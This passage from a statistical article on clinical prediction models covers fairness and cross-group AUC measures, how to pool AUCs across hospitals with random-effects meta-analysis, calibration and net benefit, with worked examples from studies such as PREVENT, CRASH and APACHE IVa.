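|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, Framingham | Men, women | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.737 |
| Stroke, three studies | Black, White | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Heart attack and stroke, PREVENT | Men, women | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |

In the PREVENT test, women have better within-group figures than men but worse cross-group figures. A health system using the equation to fill a limited prevention programme would be more likely to pass over a woman who needed a place than the figure of 0.801 suggests.

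With more than two groups, the pairwise comparisons become hard to interpret. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, reduce them to two figures per group, one comparing the group's cases with all other groups' controls and one comparing its controls with all other groups' cases. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest figure across all pairs of groups. *FairPOT* (2025) keeps the original disparity and counts a model as fair if that disparity falls below a chosen tolerance.

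### The group-level AUC and the PREVENT equation

Wang, Hong and colleagues go further and propose one figure per group. Their group-level AUC is the share of correctly ranked pairs among all case-control pairs in which at least one patient belongs to the group:

group-level AUC(m) = P(case scores above control | the case, the control or both belong to m)

Wang, Hong and colleagues tried it on PREVENT, using records from Truveta, a company that collects data from American health systems. The cohort had 554,675 people and the test set had 166,088, of whom 2,934 (1.8%) had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. They computed the AUC, which ignores when an event happened, and a concordance index, which uses the timing.

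| Group | Within-group AUC | Group-level AUC | Within-group concordance | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

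The within-group AUCs hardly differ by race, but the group-level AUC is 0.08 lower for Asian patients than for Black or White patients. Wang, Hong and colleagues present this as a disparity that the usual method misses. In the last column, however, Asian patients have the highest group-level concordance of the three racial groups, and the results for Hispanic patients and for people with public insurance also reverse.

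Wang, Hong and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical" and do not explain the reversal. It needs an explanation because the two measures count mostly the same pairs. When only 1.8% of people have an event, about 99% of the pairs in the concordance index also match a case with a control. But the index drops controls whose records end before the case's event. If follow-up differed greatly between groups, one measure might mostly count pairs in which the Asian patient was the case, and the other pairs in which the Asian patient was the control. This is only a guess, and until someone checks it, these results do not establish whether PREVENT ranks Asian patients better or worse than others.

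The measure also has problems that don't depend on this data set. Black patients made up 5.5% of the test set, so if their event rate was typical, only about 3% of the pairs in their group-level AUC compare two Black patients. The model could rank Black patients at random against each other and that AUC would barely change. The group-level AUC can also be higher for the group whose patients the model ranks worse. In the earlier example, the within-group AUC was 0.70 for hospital A and 0.60 for hospital B, but the group-level AUC is 0.82 for A and 0.87 for B.

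Merging the two directions can also hide the asymmetry that Kallus and Zhou set out to measure. The average of the two COMPAS cross-group figures is 0.71, which is between the two within-group AUCs. Wang, Hong and colleagues warn that their estimates are highly uncertain for small groups, do not capture calibration, and should not replace more detailed checks.

### Gaps that appear when every risk is correct

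The main objection to all these measures is that groups with different event rates can have very different cross-group AUCs even if the model makes no mistakes. For example, suppose a model gives every patient in two groups their exact true risk:

| Group | True risk and score | Patients | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| A | 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| B | 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
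| B | 5% | 500 | 25 | 475 |

The within-group AUCs are almost equal, at 0.66 for A and 0.67 for B. Three quarters of A's cases have a score of 30% and rank above everyone in B. The rest rank above only the B controls with a score of 5%. In the other direction, four fifths of B's cases have a score of 20% and rank above the A controls with a score of 10%, and the rest rank above nobody in A:

- Case from A, control from B: 0.75 + 0.25 × 475/875 = 0.89
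- Case from B, control from A: 0.80 × 450/800 = 0.45

The disparity is 0.44, twice that in the COMPAS data, although every prediction is right. A hospital with 500 places in a prevention programme reaches the most cases, 150, by giving every place to A's higher-risk patients. Giving the places to B's higher-risk patients would reach only 100. Raising B's scores to close the disparity would therefore make the programme less effective.

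Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating a disparity as unfair assumes that a random control from each group should face the same risk of misranking, even when the groups' event rates differ. They describe the measure as a way to diagnose possible problems. They also show that closing the gap can leave overall ranking almost unchanged. After they transformed one group's scores in the Framingham data, the cross-group AUCs were 0.761 and 0.758, and the overall AUC stayed at 0.77. But an adjusted score is no longer an estimate of the patient's risk, so a doctor could not use it with a treatment threshold of 10%.

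Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues defend the measure on moral grounds. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls to argue that people with similar medical needs should have similar chances of being ranked correctly, whichever group they belong to. In the example above, a case from B ranks below a healthy patient from A 55% of the time. This disadvantages B's patients even though the model is accurate, and a hospital might respond by adding places or looking for better predictors of risk in B. The argument is a good reason to report cross-group figures, but it does not justify treating a gap as evidence of a faulty model.

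Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues predicted death among 7,874 Minnesota residents aged 50 or older. With sex as a predictor, their model correctly ranked a man above a woman 80% of the time and a woman above a man 43% of the time. Without it, the figures were 64% and 63%, and the model's accuracy in ranking people of the same sex hardly changed. They interpreted the first result as unfair to women. But men tend to die younger, so an accurate model should produce some gap, and we can't tell from these figures alone which model is more accurate.

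A serious problem can also have little effect on the cross-group AUC. Miller and colleagues report the numbers of deaths and survivors in each of Pennsylvania's four priority tiers. A rough calculation from these counts shows that the tiers rank a Black patient who died as higher risk than a White survivor 79% of the time, and a White patient who died as higher risk than a Black survivor 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The within-group AUCs are also 0.79 for Black patients and 0.75 for White patients, so the cross-group figures add almost no information. Miller and colleagues found the problem by comparing death rates at equal scores.

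These pairs matter more when the two patients compete for the same resource. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues accept that cross-group ranking matters less when a cheap service is available to everyone eligible. Black and White patients at one hospital wait for the same intensive care beds, but patients at different hospitals usually don't. Miller and colleagues think hospitals should share beds across a region in a crisis, but doubt they would, because some Californian hospitals refused covid-19 transfers for financial reasons. When two hospitals keep their own beds and set their own thresholds, neither makes a decision that requires ranking one of its patients against one of the other's.

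## The case for measuring AUC inside each hospital

In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) propose judging a model on pairs of patients from the same hospital, because doctors usually choose among the patients in their own hospital. They consider this more relevant than the overall AUC whenever hospitals make their decisions separately.

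Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction models for clustered data*, predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery in 1,642 patients of 19 anaesthetists in Utrecht. When the model took account of which anaesthetist had treated each patient, the overall AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, but the average AUC among patients of the same anaesthetist fell from 0.63 to 0.62. Knowing the anaesthetist adds the same amount to the score of every patient that person treats, so it only helps to rank patients of different anaesthetists against each other. Adding the hospital to a multi-site model has the same effect.

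The case for comparing patients only within their own group is weaker for racial groups than for hospitals, because patients of different races often need the same beds. A hospital's own AUC includes pairs of patients from different racial groups.

### Ways to average the hospitals' AUCs

A model tested at 35 hospitals has 35 within-hospital AUCs, and most readers want a summary. Van Klaveren and colleagues compare several weighted averages. The last column below shows each average for the earlier example of hospitals A and B, which had 1,000 patients each. Hospital A had 300 cases and an AUC of 0.70, and hospital B had 30 cases and an AUC of 0.60.

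| Weight given to each hospital | What the average describes | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The average hospital | 0.65 |
| Number of patients | The hospital of an average patient | 0.65 |
| Number of cases | The hospital of an average case | 0.69 |
| Number of case-control pairs | The share of all within-hospital pairs ranked correctly | 0.69 |
| 1 / squared standard error (inverse variance) | The AUC that all hospitals share, if they share one | 0.69 |

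Weighting by pairs favours large hospitals the most. If one hospital has twice as many cases and twice as many controls as another, it has four times as many pairs.

Weighting hospitals by inverse variance gives the most precise pooled estimate if every hospital has the same true AUC. If the true AUCs differ, the weighted average mostly reflects the hospitals with the most data. It also tends to give more weight to hospitals with high AUCs, because the standard error of an AUC gets smaller as the AUC approaches 1.

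### Brain injury at 35 hospitals

Van Klaveren and colleagues tried these averages on data from CRASH, an international trial of a steroid treatment for head injury. They used 2,081 patients with moderate or severe brain injury from 35 European centres, leaving out centres with five or fewer deaths. Of these patients, 553 (27%) died. The included centres were small, with a median of 33 patients. The model predicted death within six months from age, movement in response to stimulation, and whether the pupils reacted to light. Because the data included when patients died, the researchers used the concordance index.

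The overall AUC was 0.80. The middle half of the centres ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so about a quarter were at or below 0.70. Averaging the same 35 centre results gave 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 with inverse-variance weights. One centre had 494 of the patients and another had 107 of the deaths, so they dominated some of the averages. A small centre with a high AUC also gained weight because its standard error was unusually small.

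The overall AUC of 0.80 is higher than one of these averages and lower than the other, so whether the cross-hospital pairs seem to have inflated it depends on which average you compare it with.

### Random effects and the prediction interval

Van Klaveren and colleagues recommend a random-effects average when AUCs vary between hospitals by more than chance would explain. This method assumes that each hospital has its own true AUC, and that these true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The observed AUC at hospital k differs from the true one by a random error with variance s²ₖ, which is larger when the hospital has fewer cases. The estimated mean is:

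μ = Σ wₖ AUCₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = 1 / (s²ₖ + τ²)

The standard error of the pooled estimate is SE = 1 / √(Σ wₖ). When τ² is large compared with the random errors, the weights become nearly equal, so no single hospital can dominate the estimate.

A common estimate of the between-hospital variance τ², named after DerSimonian and Laird, starts with the inverse-variance weights vₖ = 1/s²ₖ and the average A that they give. It then measures how far the hospitals are from that average:

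Q = Σ vₖ (AUCₖ − A)²

If all K hospitals had the same true AUC, Q would be about K − 1. Anything above that suggests real differences:

τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σ vₖ − Σ vₖ² / Σ vₖ), or 0 if this is negative

Researchers often also report I², the share of the variation that chance does not explain, which is (Q − (K − 1)) / Q. The 95% prediction interval is the range in which the AUC of a new hospital should fall:

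μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here t is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. It is about 2.03 for 35 hospitals but 3.18 for five, because variation between hospitals is harder to estimate precisely from only a few.

For the European centres, the random-effects mean was 0.77, τ² was 0.0072 and I² was 76%. The prediction interval ran from 0.60 to 0.95.

A hospital considering the model should look at the prediction interval, because the mean describes the average across hospitals rather than the AUC to expect at a single new one. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.74 to 0.80. Adding enough hospitals would make that confidence interval arbitrarily narrow, but it would not make the hospitals more alike. The standard deviation of the true AUCs, τ, is about 0.085, so even with unlimited data the prediction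 interval would extend about 0.17 on either side of the mean. If the true AUCs are normally distributed, about one new hospital in five would have an AUC below 0.70.

The interval applies only to hospitals that resemble the ones in the study. Van Klaveren and colleagues also tested the model on 1,421 patients at 21 Asian centres, where the mean was 0.75, the overall index was 0.74, and the prediction interval was much narrower, from 0.67 to 0.83. These results don't show which interval applies to a hospital outside both regions.

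### The logit scale

An AUC cannot exceed 1, but a symmetrical interval can. If the European mean had been 0.85 with the same variation between centres, the upper limit would have been about 1.02. Many researchers therefore convert each AUC to its logit before averaging:

logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

On the logit scale, the standard error is the original one divided by AUC × (1 − AUC). Many papers report only a confidence interval, but the researcher can calculate the standard error from its limits. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) does this by subtracting the logit of the lower limit from the logit of the upper limit and dividing by 2 × 1.96. After averaging, the researcher converts the mean and its confidence interval back to AUCs.

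The choice of scale is disputed. In the European brain-injury data, van Klaveren and colleagues found the results closer to a normal distribution on the original scale, and they advise checking both. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, prefer the logit scale in general. They simulated sets of 1,000 studies, each with 500,000 patients, so random error was negligible. When the strength of a predictor varied between studies, the true AUCs were often skewed, and taking logits removed much of the skew. They add that a check on real data can't easily separate the shape of the distribution of true AUCs from random error. This is a serious problem when half the centres have 33 patients or fewer, so the logit scale seems the better default.

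For a hospital worried about poor performance, the choice matters little in the two real examples:

| Data | Interval on the original scale | Interval on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Brain injury, 35 European centres | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.58 to 0.89 |
| QRISK2 (heart disease and stroke risk), 25 British general practices | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.67 to 0.92 |

The lower limit falls by only 0.02 in each case. Most of the change is at the upper end, where the original scale gives values that are too high.

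### Holding out one hospital at a time

The 35 European centres also supplied the data for building the model, so their results don't show how well it would have performed at a new hospital. Internal-external cross-validation addresses this by holding out each hospital in turn and testing the model there. The researcher repeats every step of model building each time and can then combine the held-out hospitals' AUCs with the random-effects formulas. *Developing clinical prediction models* advises building the final model from all the patients, so that no data are wasted.

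Ordinary cross-validation assigns patients to folds at random, which usually puts patients from every hospital in both the training and the test data. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind and a test on new hospitals. In the first, the researchers spread each hospital's stays across ten folds, 813 stays in all, so the model could learn an adjustment for every hospital and use it in testing. In the second, they tested the model on 626 stays at 20 other hospitals, for which it had no adjustment. The first test suits a hospital that contributed data and wants to use the model on its next patients, while the second suits a hospital that is buying the model.

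The gap between a model's AUC within its training hospitals and its AUC at other hospitals depends partly on the type of model. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) reports simulations with eight hospitals in which the same predictor could matter more at one hospital than at another. More complex machine-learning models had higher AUCs than logistic regression in cross-validation within the training hospitals. But as the differences between hospitals grew, their AUCs fell further than logistic regression's at the hospitals left out of training.

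Nijman, Borensztajn and colleagues (2021), in *A clinical prediction model to identify children at risk for revisits*, provide a small example with real patients. They studied 98,561 children whom five European emergency departments had sent home. The model predicted which children would return within a week and be seriously ill, which almost always meant that the hospital admitted them. It used facts from the first visit, such as age, symptoms, triage urgency and vital signs. The researchers held out each hospital in turn:

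| Hospital held out | Serious revisits | Event rate | AUC | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus MC, Rotterdam | 283 | 2.2% | 0.71 | 0.017 |
| Maasstad, Rotterdam | 159 | 2.1% | 0.75 | 0.023 |
| St Mary's, London | 115 | 0.9% | 0.69 | 0.028 |
| Fernando da Fonseca, Lisbon | 340 | 0.7% | 0.72 | 0.016 |
| Medical University, Vienna | 129 | 0.7% | 0.61 | 0.027 |

The standard errors come from a standard formula because the published confidence intervals look too narrow for so few events. The Erasmus MC interval, for example, is only 0.70 to 0.72.

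The random-effects mean AUC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). The final model's AUC on all the children together was 0.73 after a correction for overfitting. Doctors in Vienna could not have told from either figure that the model would rank only 61% of their pairs correctly.

Nijman and colleagues do not give a prediction interval, but the formulas above give one. Q is about 18, compared with the 4 expected by chance, so τ² is about 0.0015 and τ is about 0.04. The interval is then 0.70 ± 3.18 × √(0.0015 + 0.0004), or 0.56 to 0.84. The model could therefore be nearly useless or quite good at a sixth hospital. Five hospitals are too few to support Nijman and colleagues' conclusion that cross-validation showed the model to be robust in all settings, and Vienna's result is evidence against it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) similarly warns that the uncertainty is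 very high when this method is used with only a few centres.

Results can also vary widely between places in larger collections of data. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) held out, in turn, each of 14 studies of patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, 11,931 patients in all. The mean AUC was 0.74, but individual studies ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. A team that tested the model on only one study could have thought it excellent or no better than chance, depending on the study. Some of these studies were trials with many hospitals, so their AUCs still include pairs of patients from different hospitals.

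Dividing data by region has the same drawback. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* describes holding out each of Norway's four health regions, with private hospitals as a fifth group. This tests whether a model works in a new region, but each group's AUC still includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals.

AUCs do not always vary this much. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* held out one hospital at a time and found a mean AUC of 0.82 and an I² of 0%, so chance could explain all the differences in AUC between hospitals.

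### Hospitals with few cases

A hospital with 30 cases can compute its own AUC, but the result may be far from the true value. A random-effects average doesn't solve this problem because it describes hospitals in general, not any one of them. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) use data from the other hospitals to stabilize each hospital's estimate.

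They fit a regression that relates the model's scores to the outcomes at all the hospitals together:

logit(risk of patient i at hospital k) = β₀ + aₖ + bₖ × scoreᵢ

β₀ is the original model's constant. Each hospital has its own intercept aₖ, which raises or lowers all its risks, and its own slope bₖ. If the slope is 1, the scores separate high-risk from low-risk patients as strongly as the original model implies. A slope below 1 means that they separate them less well. The regression treats the hospitals' intercepts and slopes as draws from a common distribution, so it pulls extreme estimates toward the average, and it does this most strongly for hospitals with little data. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

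The last step is to compute the AUC that the hospital would have if these adjusted risks were exactly right, which is called the calibrated model-based concordance. In the earlier example, half of group A had a true risk of 30% and half had 10%, for an AUC of 0.66. If the slope were only 0.5, those risks would move to about 23% and 13%, and the AUC would fall to 0.58.

Van Klaveren and colleagues tested the method in 2,000 repetitions of a simulation of 40 hospitals, with 200 patients each and an event rate of about 15%. The ordinary AUC was right on average, but at a typical hospital its standard deviation across repetitions was 0.048, compared with 0.023 for the new measure. The typical total error, which includes both bias and random variation, was 0.047 for the ordinary AUC and 0.028 for the new measure.

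The gain in precision comes at the cost of bias, which is largest at the hospitals with the most unusual AUCs:

| Simulated hospital | True AUC | Average shrunken estimate | Typical error, ordinary AUC | Typical error, shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUC | 0.664 | 0.715 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| Near the middle | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| Highest AUC | 0.803 | 0.770 | 0.039 | 0.038 |

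Shrinkage more than halves the error at the middle hospital but doesn't help at the worst one, where it overstates the AUC by about 0.05. Someone using it to search for hospitals with an AUC below 0.70 would usually miss this one. The ordinary AUC is unbiased there but varies a lot, so someone relying on it could also miss the problem. Reporting both measures with their confidence intervals makes sense. Shrinkage needs roughly ten or more hospitals to estimate how much the AUC varies between them, so it would not have suited the five emergency departments. The two measures become more alike as the number of patients per hospital increases.

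### What authors should report

In 2023 a group of statisticians and epidemiologists published TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist for studies whose patients come from several hospitals, regions or earlier studies. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, developed it with two rounds of comments from a panel of 77 researchers, doctors and journal editors. It has 19 main items, several of which concern differences between hospitals. They ask authors to:

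- describe how they handled and measured differences in performance between hospitals
- report performance with uncertainty intervals, both overall and for each hospital
- report how much performance varied, and take this into account when interpreting the main result
- discuss whether the model would work in other settings and subgroups

A companion paper with the same title suggests plotting each hospital's result with its confidence interval, combining the results with a random-effects model, and reporting τ², I² or a prediction interval. If performance varies a lot, the paper recommends finding out whether patients differ between hospitals or the model's weights are wrong for some hospitals.

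The checklist covers only reporting, and Debray and colleagues say that it does not prescribe how to do a study. It also doesn't specify whether the "overall" figure should be the AUC of all patients together or an average of the hospitals' AUCs. Depending on that choice, authors using the European brain-injury data could have reported 0.80 or anything from 0.75 to 0.84. If the data do not identify the hospitals, or the hospitals are too small to analyse separately, authors may say so and follow the original TRIPOD checklist, which has no items on differences between hospitals.

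## The case for judging calibration and treatment decisions instead

An AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, even when it is calculated separately for every hospital and patient group. Doctors who treat patients above a risk threshold also need the predicted risks to be accurate. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that researchers report calibration and the quality of treatment decisions as well as the AUC. The paper is the published version of the group's guidance on 32 performance measures.

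### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the good and bad results of using a model at a given threshold. It counts the true positives (flagged patients who have the event), subtracts a weighted count of the false positives (flagged patients who don't), and divides by the number of patients:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At a threshold t of 10%, doctors accept up to nine false positives per true positive, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive (0.1 / 0.9).

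In a new example, hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will have the event. The patients are the same at both, and the model ranks them in the same order, so the AUC is identical. The predicted risks are correct at A but only half as high at B. At a 10% threshold, the results are:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 55 |
| False positives | 200 | 60 |
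| Missed cases | 20 | 45 |
| Accuracy (share classified correctly) | 78% | 89.5% |
| Net benefit | 0.080 − 0.200/9 = 0.058 | 0.055 − 0.060/9 = 0.048 |

Per 1,000 patients, Hospital B misses 25 more cases than A but raises 140 fewer false alarms. If one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, avoiding those 140 makes up for about 16 missed cases, so B is still worse off by the equivalent of about nine. B nevertheless has higher accuracy, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

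A model is useful only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone at A or B would also give 0 (0.100 − 0.900/9), so both hospitals are better off with the model.

A model with a high AUC can add little net benefit over treating everyone. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and its AUC was 0.91. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Offering advanced surgery to all the women would have a net benefit of 0.43. The model adds little at this threshold because nearly half the women had cancer, and doctors who would offer advanced surgery at a 10% risk would offer it to most of them anyway. At a 40% threshold, the net benefit of offering it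 to everyone falls to 0.14, leaving much more room for a model to help.

### The recommended measures

Van Calster and colleagues don't want to abandon the AUC. They consider four things essential to report:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed event rates across the range of risks
- a measure of clinical value such as net benefit, plotted over a range of reasonable thresholds (a decision curve)
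- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event

They prefer measures that are "proper", meaning that incorrect risks can't be expected to score better than the correct ones. They also want each measure either to describe statistical performance alone or to account correctly for the consequences of errors. Of the 32 measures, 17 meet both requirements and 14 meet one. Only the F1 score, a popular measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, meets neither. The AUC is proper only in a weak sense, because any predictions that rank patients in the same order as the correct risks score equally well.

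The test data for the ovarian tumour model contained 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this by fitting a logistic regression with the model's own score as the only predictor, which shifts and rescales the risks without changing their order. The AUC stayed the same and the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy and F1 got markedly worse. A developer who used accuracy to choose between the two versions would have kept the original, miscalibrated one.

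The simplest check of calibration in a group is the ratio of observed to predicted events. If the model predicts 100 events at hospital A and 50 at hospital B, and 100 occur at each, the ratio is 1 at A and 2 at B. Errors that cancel out can still give a ratio of 1, for example when predicted risks are too low for healthy patients and too high for sick ones, so each group also needs its own calibration plot. These plots don't show whether the model is right for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues think is practically impossible to achieve.

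### Criticism of fairness metrics

Researchers who compare models across racial groups often use other measures. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviews metrics meant to detect whether a model disadvantages particular groups. The published version, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), lists 63 metrics from 42 publications. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one of those measures clinical value.

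The 2025 version reports that more than half of its 62 metrics depend on a threshold, which researchers often choose without a medical reason. Yang and colleagues, for example, used a 50% threshold for demonstration when they compared false positive rates between groups of intensive care patients. Most metrics also come without confidence intervals, although the groups can be very small.

Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs between groups only if calibration is compared too. They advise against the cross-group AUC and the disparity measure based on it, because these have had too little testing in medicine and their purpose is unclear. These objections don't establish that the measures are wrong, and Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues have since tried similar ones on several medical data sets.

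Matos and colleagues also question whether equal performance is the right goal. AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 in two groups differ by as much as AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, but the consequences for patients may be very different. They would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group. This seems sensible, because a developer can remove a gap by making the model worse for the group in which it performs better, and because some gaps, as Pfohl and colleagues stress, arise from differences between the patients themselves.

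Net benefit can also mislead when compared between hospitals, because it cannot exceed the event rate. At the hospitals in the sepsis study with event rates of 2.2% and 7.1%, a perfect model would have net benefits of 0.022 and 0.071, but the lower figure would not mean that the model served the first hospital worse. Hospitals A and B could be compared directly only because their event rates were equal. Comparing two ways of making decisions within the same group is safer. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues did this with models of type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people from the UK Biobank. At a threshold of 15%, a model that included ethnicity had a higher net benefit for Asian and Black people than a model that left it out.

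### Severity scores in intensive care

Two studies of American intensive care units found that AUC and calibration can give different impressions of the same groups. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* examined SOFA and two scores that predict death in hospital, APACHE IVa and OASIS. APACHE IVa uses 142 variables from the first day of intensive care and was tested on 122,919 admissions in eICU, a database covering 208 hospitals. OASIS uses ten variables and was tested on 43,823 admissions to one hospital in Boston. The death counts below come from the study's preprint.

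| Group | APACHE IVa: AUC | APACHE IVa: deaths observed / predicted | APACHE IVa: ratio | OASIS: AUC | OASIS: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.87 | 1,219 / 1,813 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hispanic | 0.89 | 442 / 608 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| White | 0.86 | 8,732 / 11,456 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Asian | 0.86 | 169 / 220 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

APACHE IVa overpredicted deaths in every group, and most of all for Black patients. The difference between Black and White patients was statistically significant for both scores. The AUCs alone would not show this problem, because APACHE IVa's AUC was at least as high for Black patients as for White patients.

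Much of the error is common to all groups. APACHE IVa predicted 14,097 deaths and 10,562 occurred, a ratio of 0.75. The gap between the groups' ratios, 0.67 and 0.76, is smaller than the gap between 0.76 and 1, where predicted and observed deaths would match. The difference between groups could still affect decisions. Hospitals use these scores to compare the quality of intensive care units, and a unit with mostly Black patients would appear to save more lives than an equally good unit with mostly White patients. If a hospital used the scores to ration care, doctors could also withhold treatment from some patients because the model overestimated their risk of death.

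How much harm this does depends on where the errors occur. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped intensive care stays by patient characteristics relevant to survival. APACHE IVa overpredicted deaths mainly in a low-risk group containing half the stays they tested, where it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. They found no overprediction in a moderate-risk group. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that many of the errors would not change a decision made at a high threshold. For example, a predicted risk of 4% and a true risk of 2% are both well below a threshold of 20%.

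Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, studied an earlier version of the score, APACHE IV, in the public part of the eICU database. Its AUC and accuracy were both higher for African American patients than for White patients. But accuracy depends partly on the death rate. If 5% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 95% of the time. To remove this effect, they reweighted the deaths and survivors to give both groups the same death rate, and adjusted the predicted risks to match. They then averaged performance over the range between the two groups' actual death rates. Measured this way, the model did worse for African American patients than for White patients.

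They also calculated how well the model would have performed with perfect recalibration in each group. It would have performed better for African American patients than for White patients, consistent with its higher AUC for African American patients. The model's actual predictions did not have this advantage because they were badly miscalibrated for African American patients, while miscalibration hardly reduced its performance for White patients.

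These results illustrate well how measures can disagree, but they are weak evidence about APACHE IV. About 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so only about one in a hundred was an African American patient who died. The confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion. In the full database, Flores and colleagues found the same pattern, but much smaller, and they describe the model's quality as quite similar for the two groups.

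This conclusion is milder than the ratios of 0.67 and 0.76 suggest, possibly because the ratio includes every excess predicted death, even those among low-risk patients, while the measure used by Flores and colleagues includes only errors in a limited range of risks. Errors near a known threshold matter most for decisions made at that threshold.

### What recalibration can repair

The main defence of the AUC is that wrong risk levels are often easier to correct than poor ranking. If Hospital B doubles every predicted risk, it will flag the same patients as A, and its net benefit will rise from 0.048 to 0.058. It could instead keep the predicted risks unchanged and set its own threshold at 5%.

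Suppose a third hospital, C, also has 100 cases among 1,000 patients. Its model gives risks that are correct on average, but its predictors are weak. At a 10% threshold it flags 50 cases and 250 controls:

net benefit = 0.050 − 0.250/9 = 0.022

At hospital C, one in six of the flagged patients has the event, and one in 14 of the others. These rates match the model's predictions, so recalibration can't help, and C needs better predictors or a different model. Hospital B has a higher net benefit than C even before recalibration. A hospital that knows both its AUC and its calibration can tell whether its problem is poor discrimination or poor calibration, while from net benefit alone it can tell only that something is wrong.

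Likewise, if a hospital recalibrates the model separately for each racial group, each within-group AUC stays the same, while the cross-group AUCs can change. Recalibrating could correct a shift that had led doctors to treat too few patients in one group. But it makes race an input to the score, which may raise legal problems similar to those that Kallus and Zhou mention for separate thresholds.

Recalibration can also hide a problem that someone should investigate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that poor calibration often means researchers have misunderstood the setting where they are using the model. If predicted risks are too low at B because B's laboratory measures something differently, doubling them will work only until the laboratory changes its method.

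Neither calibration nor the AUC can show that a model predicts the wrong outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. As Modenesi and colleagues explain, the algorithm predicted health care costs, and its scores were roughly calibrated for costs in both Black and White patients. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, so the scores understated Black patients' need for care.

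In synthetic data based on that study, Modenesi and colleagues converted the scores into predictions of chronic illness. They found no detectable error overall, because predictions that were too low for the sickest patients in both racial groups offset predictions that were too high for the rest. Black patients were overrepresented among the sickest, and even among those patients a gap between Black and White patients remained. A single calibration figure for each racial group would have mixed these two problems, which may need different solutions. One is better predictions for very sick patients in general, and the other is a correction for the difference between equally sick Black and White patients.

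### The need for an agreed threshold

Net benefit depends on a judgement about how many false alarms a true positive is worth. At nine, A's 280 alerts are better than B's 115. If doctors would accept only five, the weight becomes one fifth and the order reverses:

- A's alerts: 0.080 − 0.200/5 = 0.040
- B's alerts: 0.055 − 0.060/5 = 0.043

Accepting five false alarms per true positive corresponds to a threshold of about 17%. Both thresholds fall within the 5% to 40% range that clinicians suggested for the ovarian tumour model, so reasonable doctors could disagree about which set of alerts is better. A decision curve shows net benefit at every threshold in the range. Doctors don't need to agree on a single threshold if one model is better throughout, but if the curves cross, the choice of model depends on their judgement.

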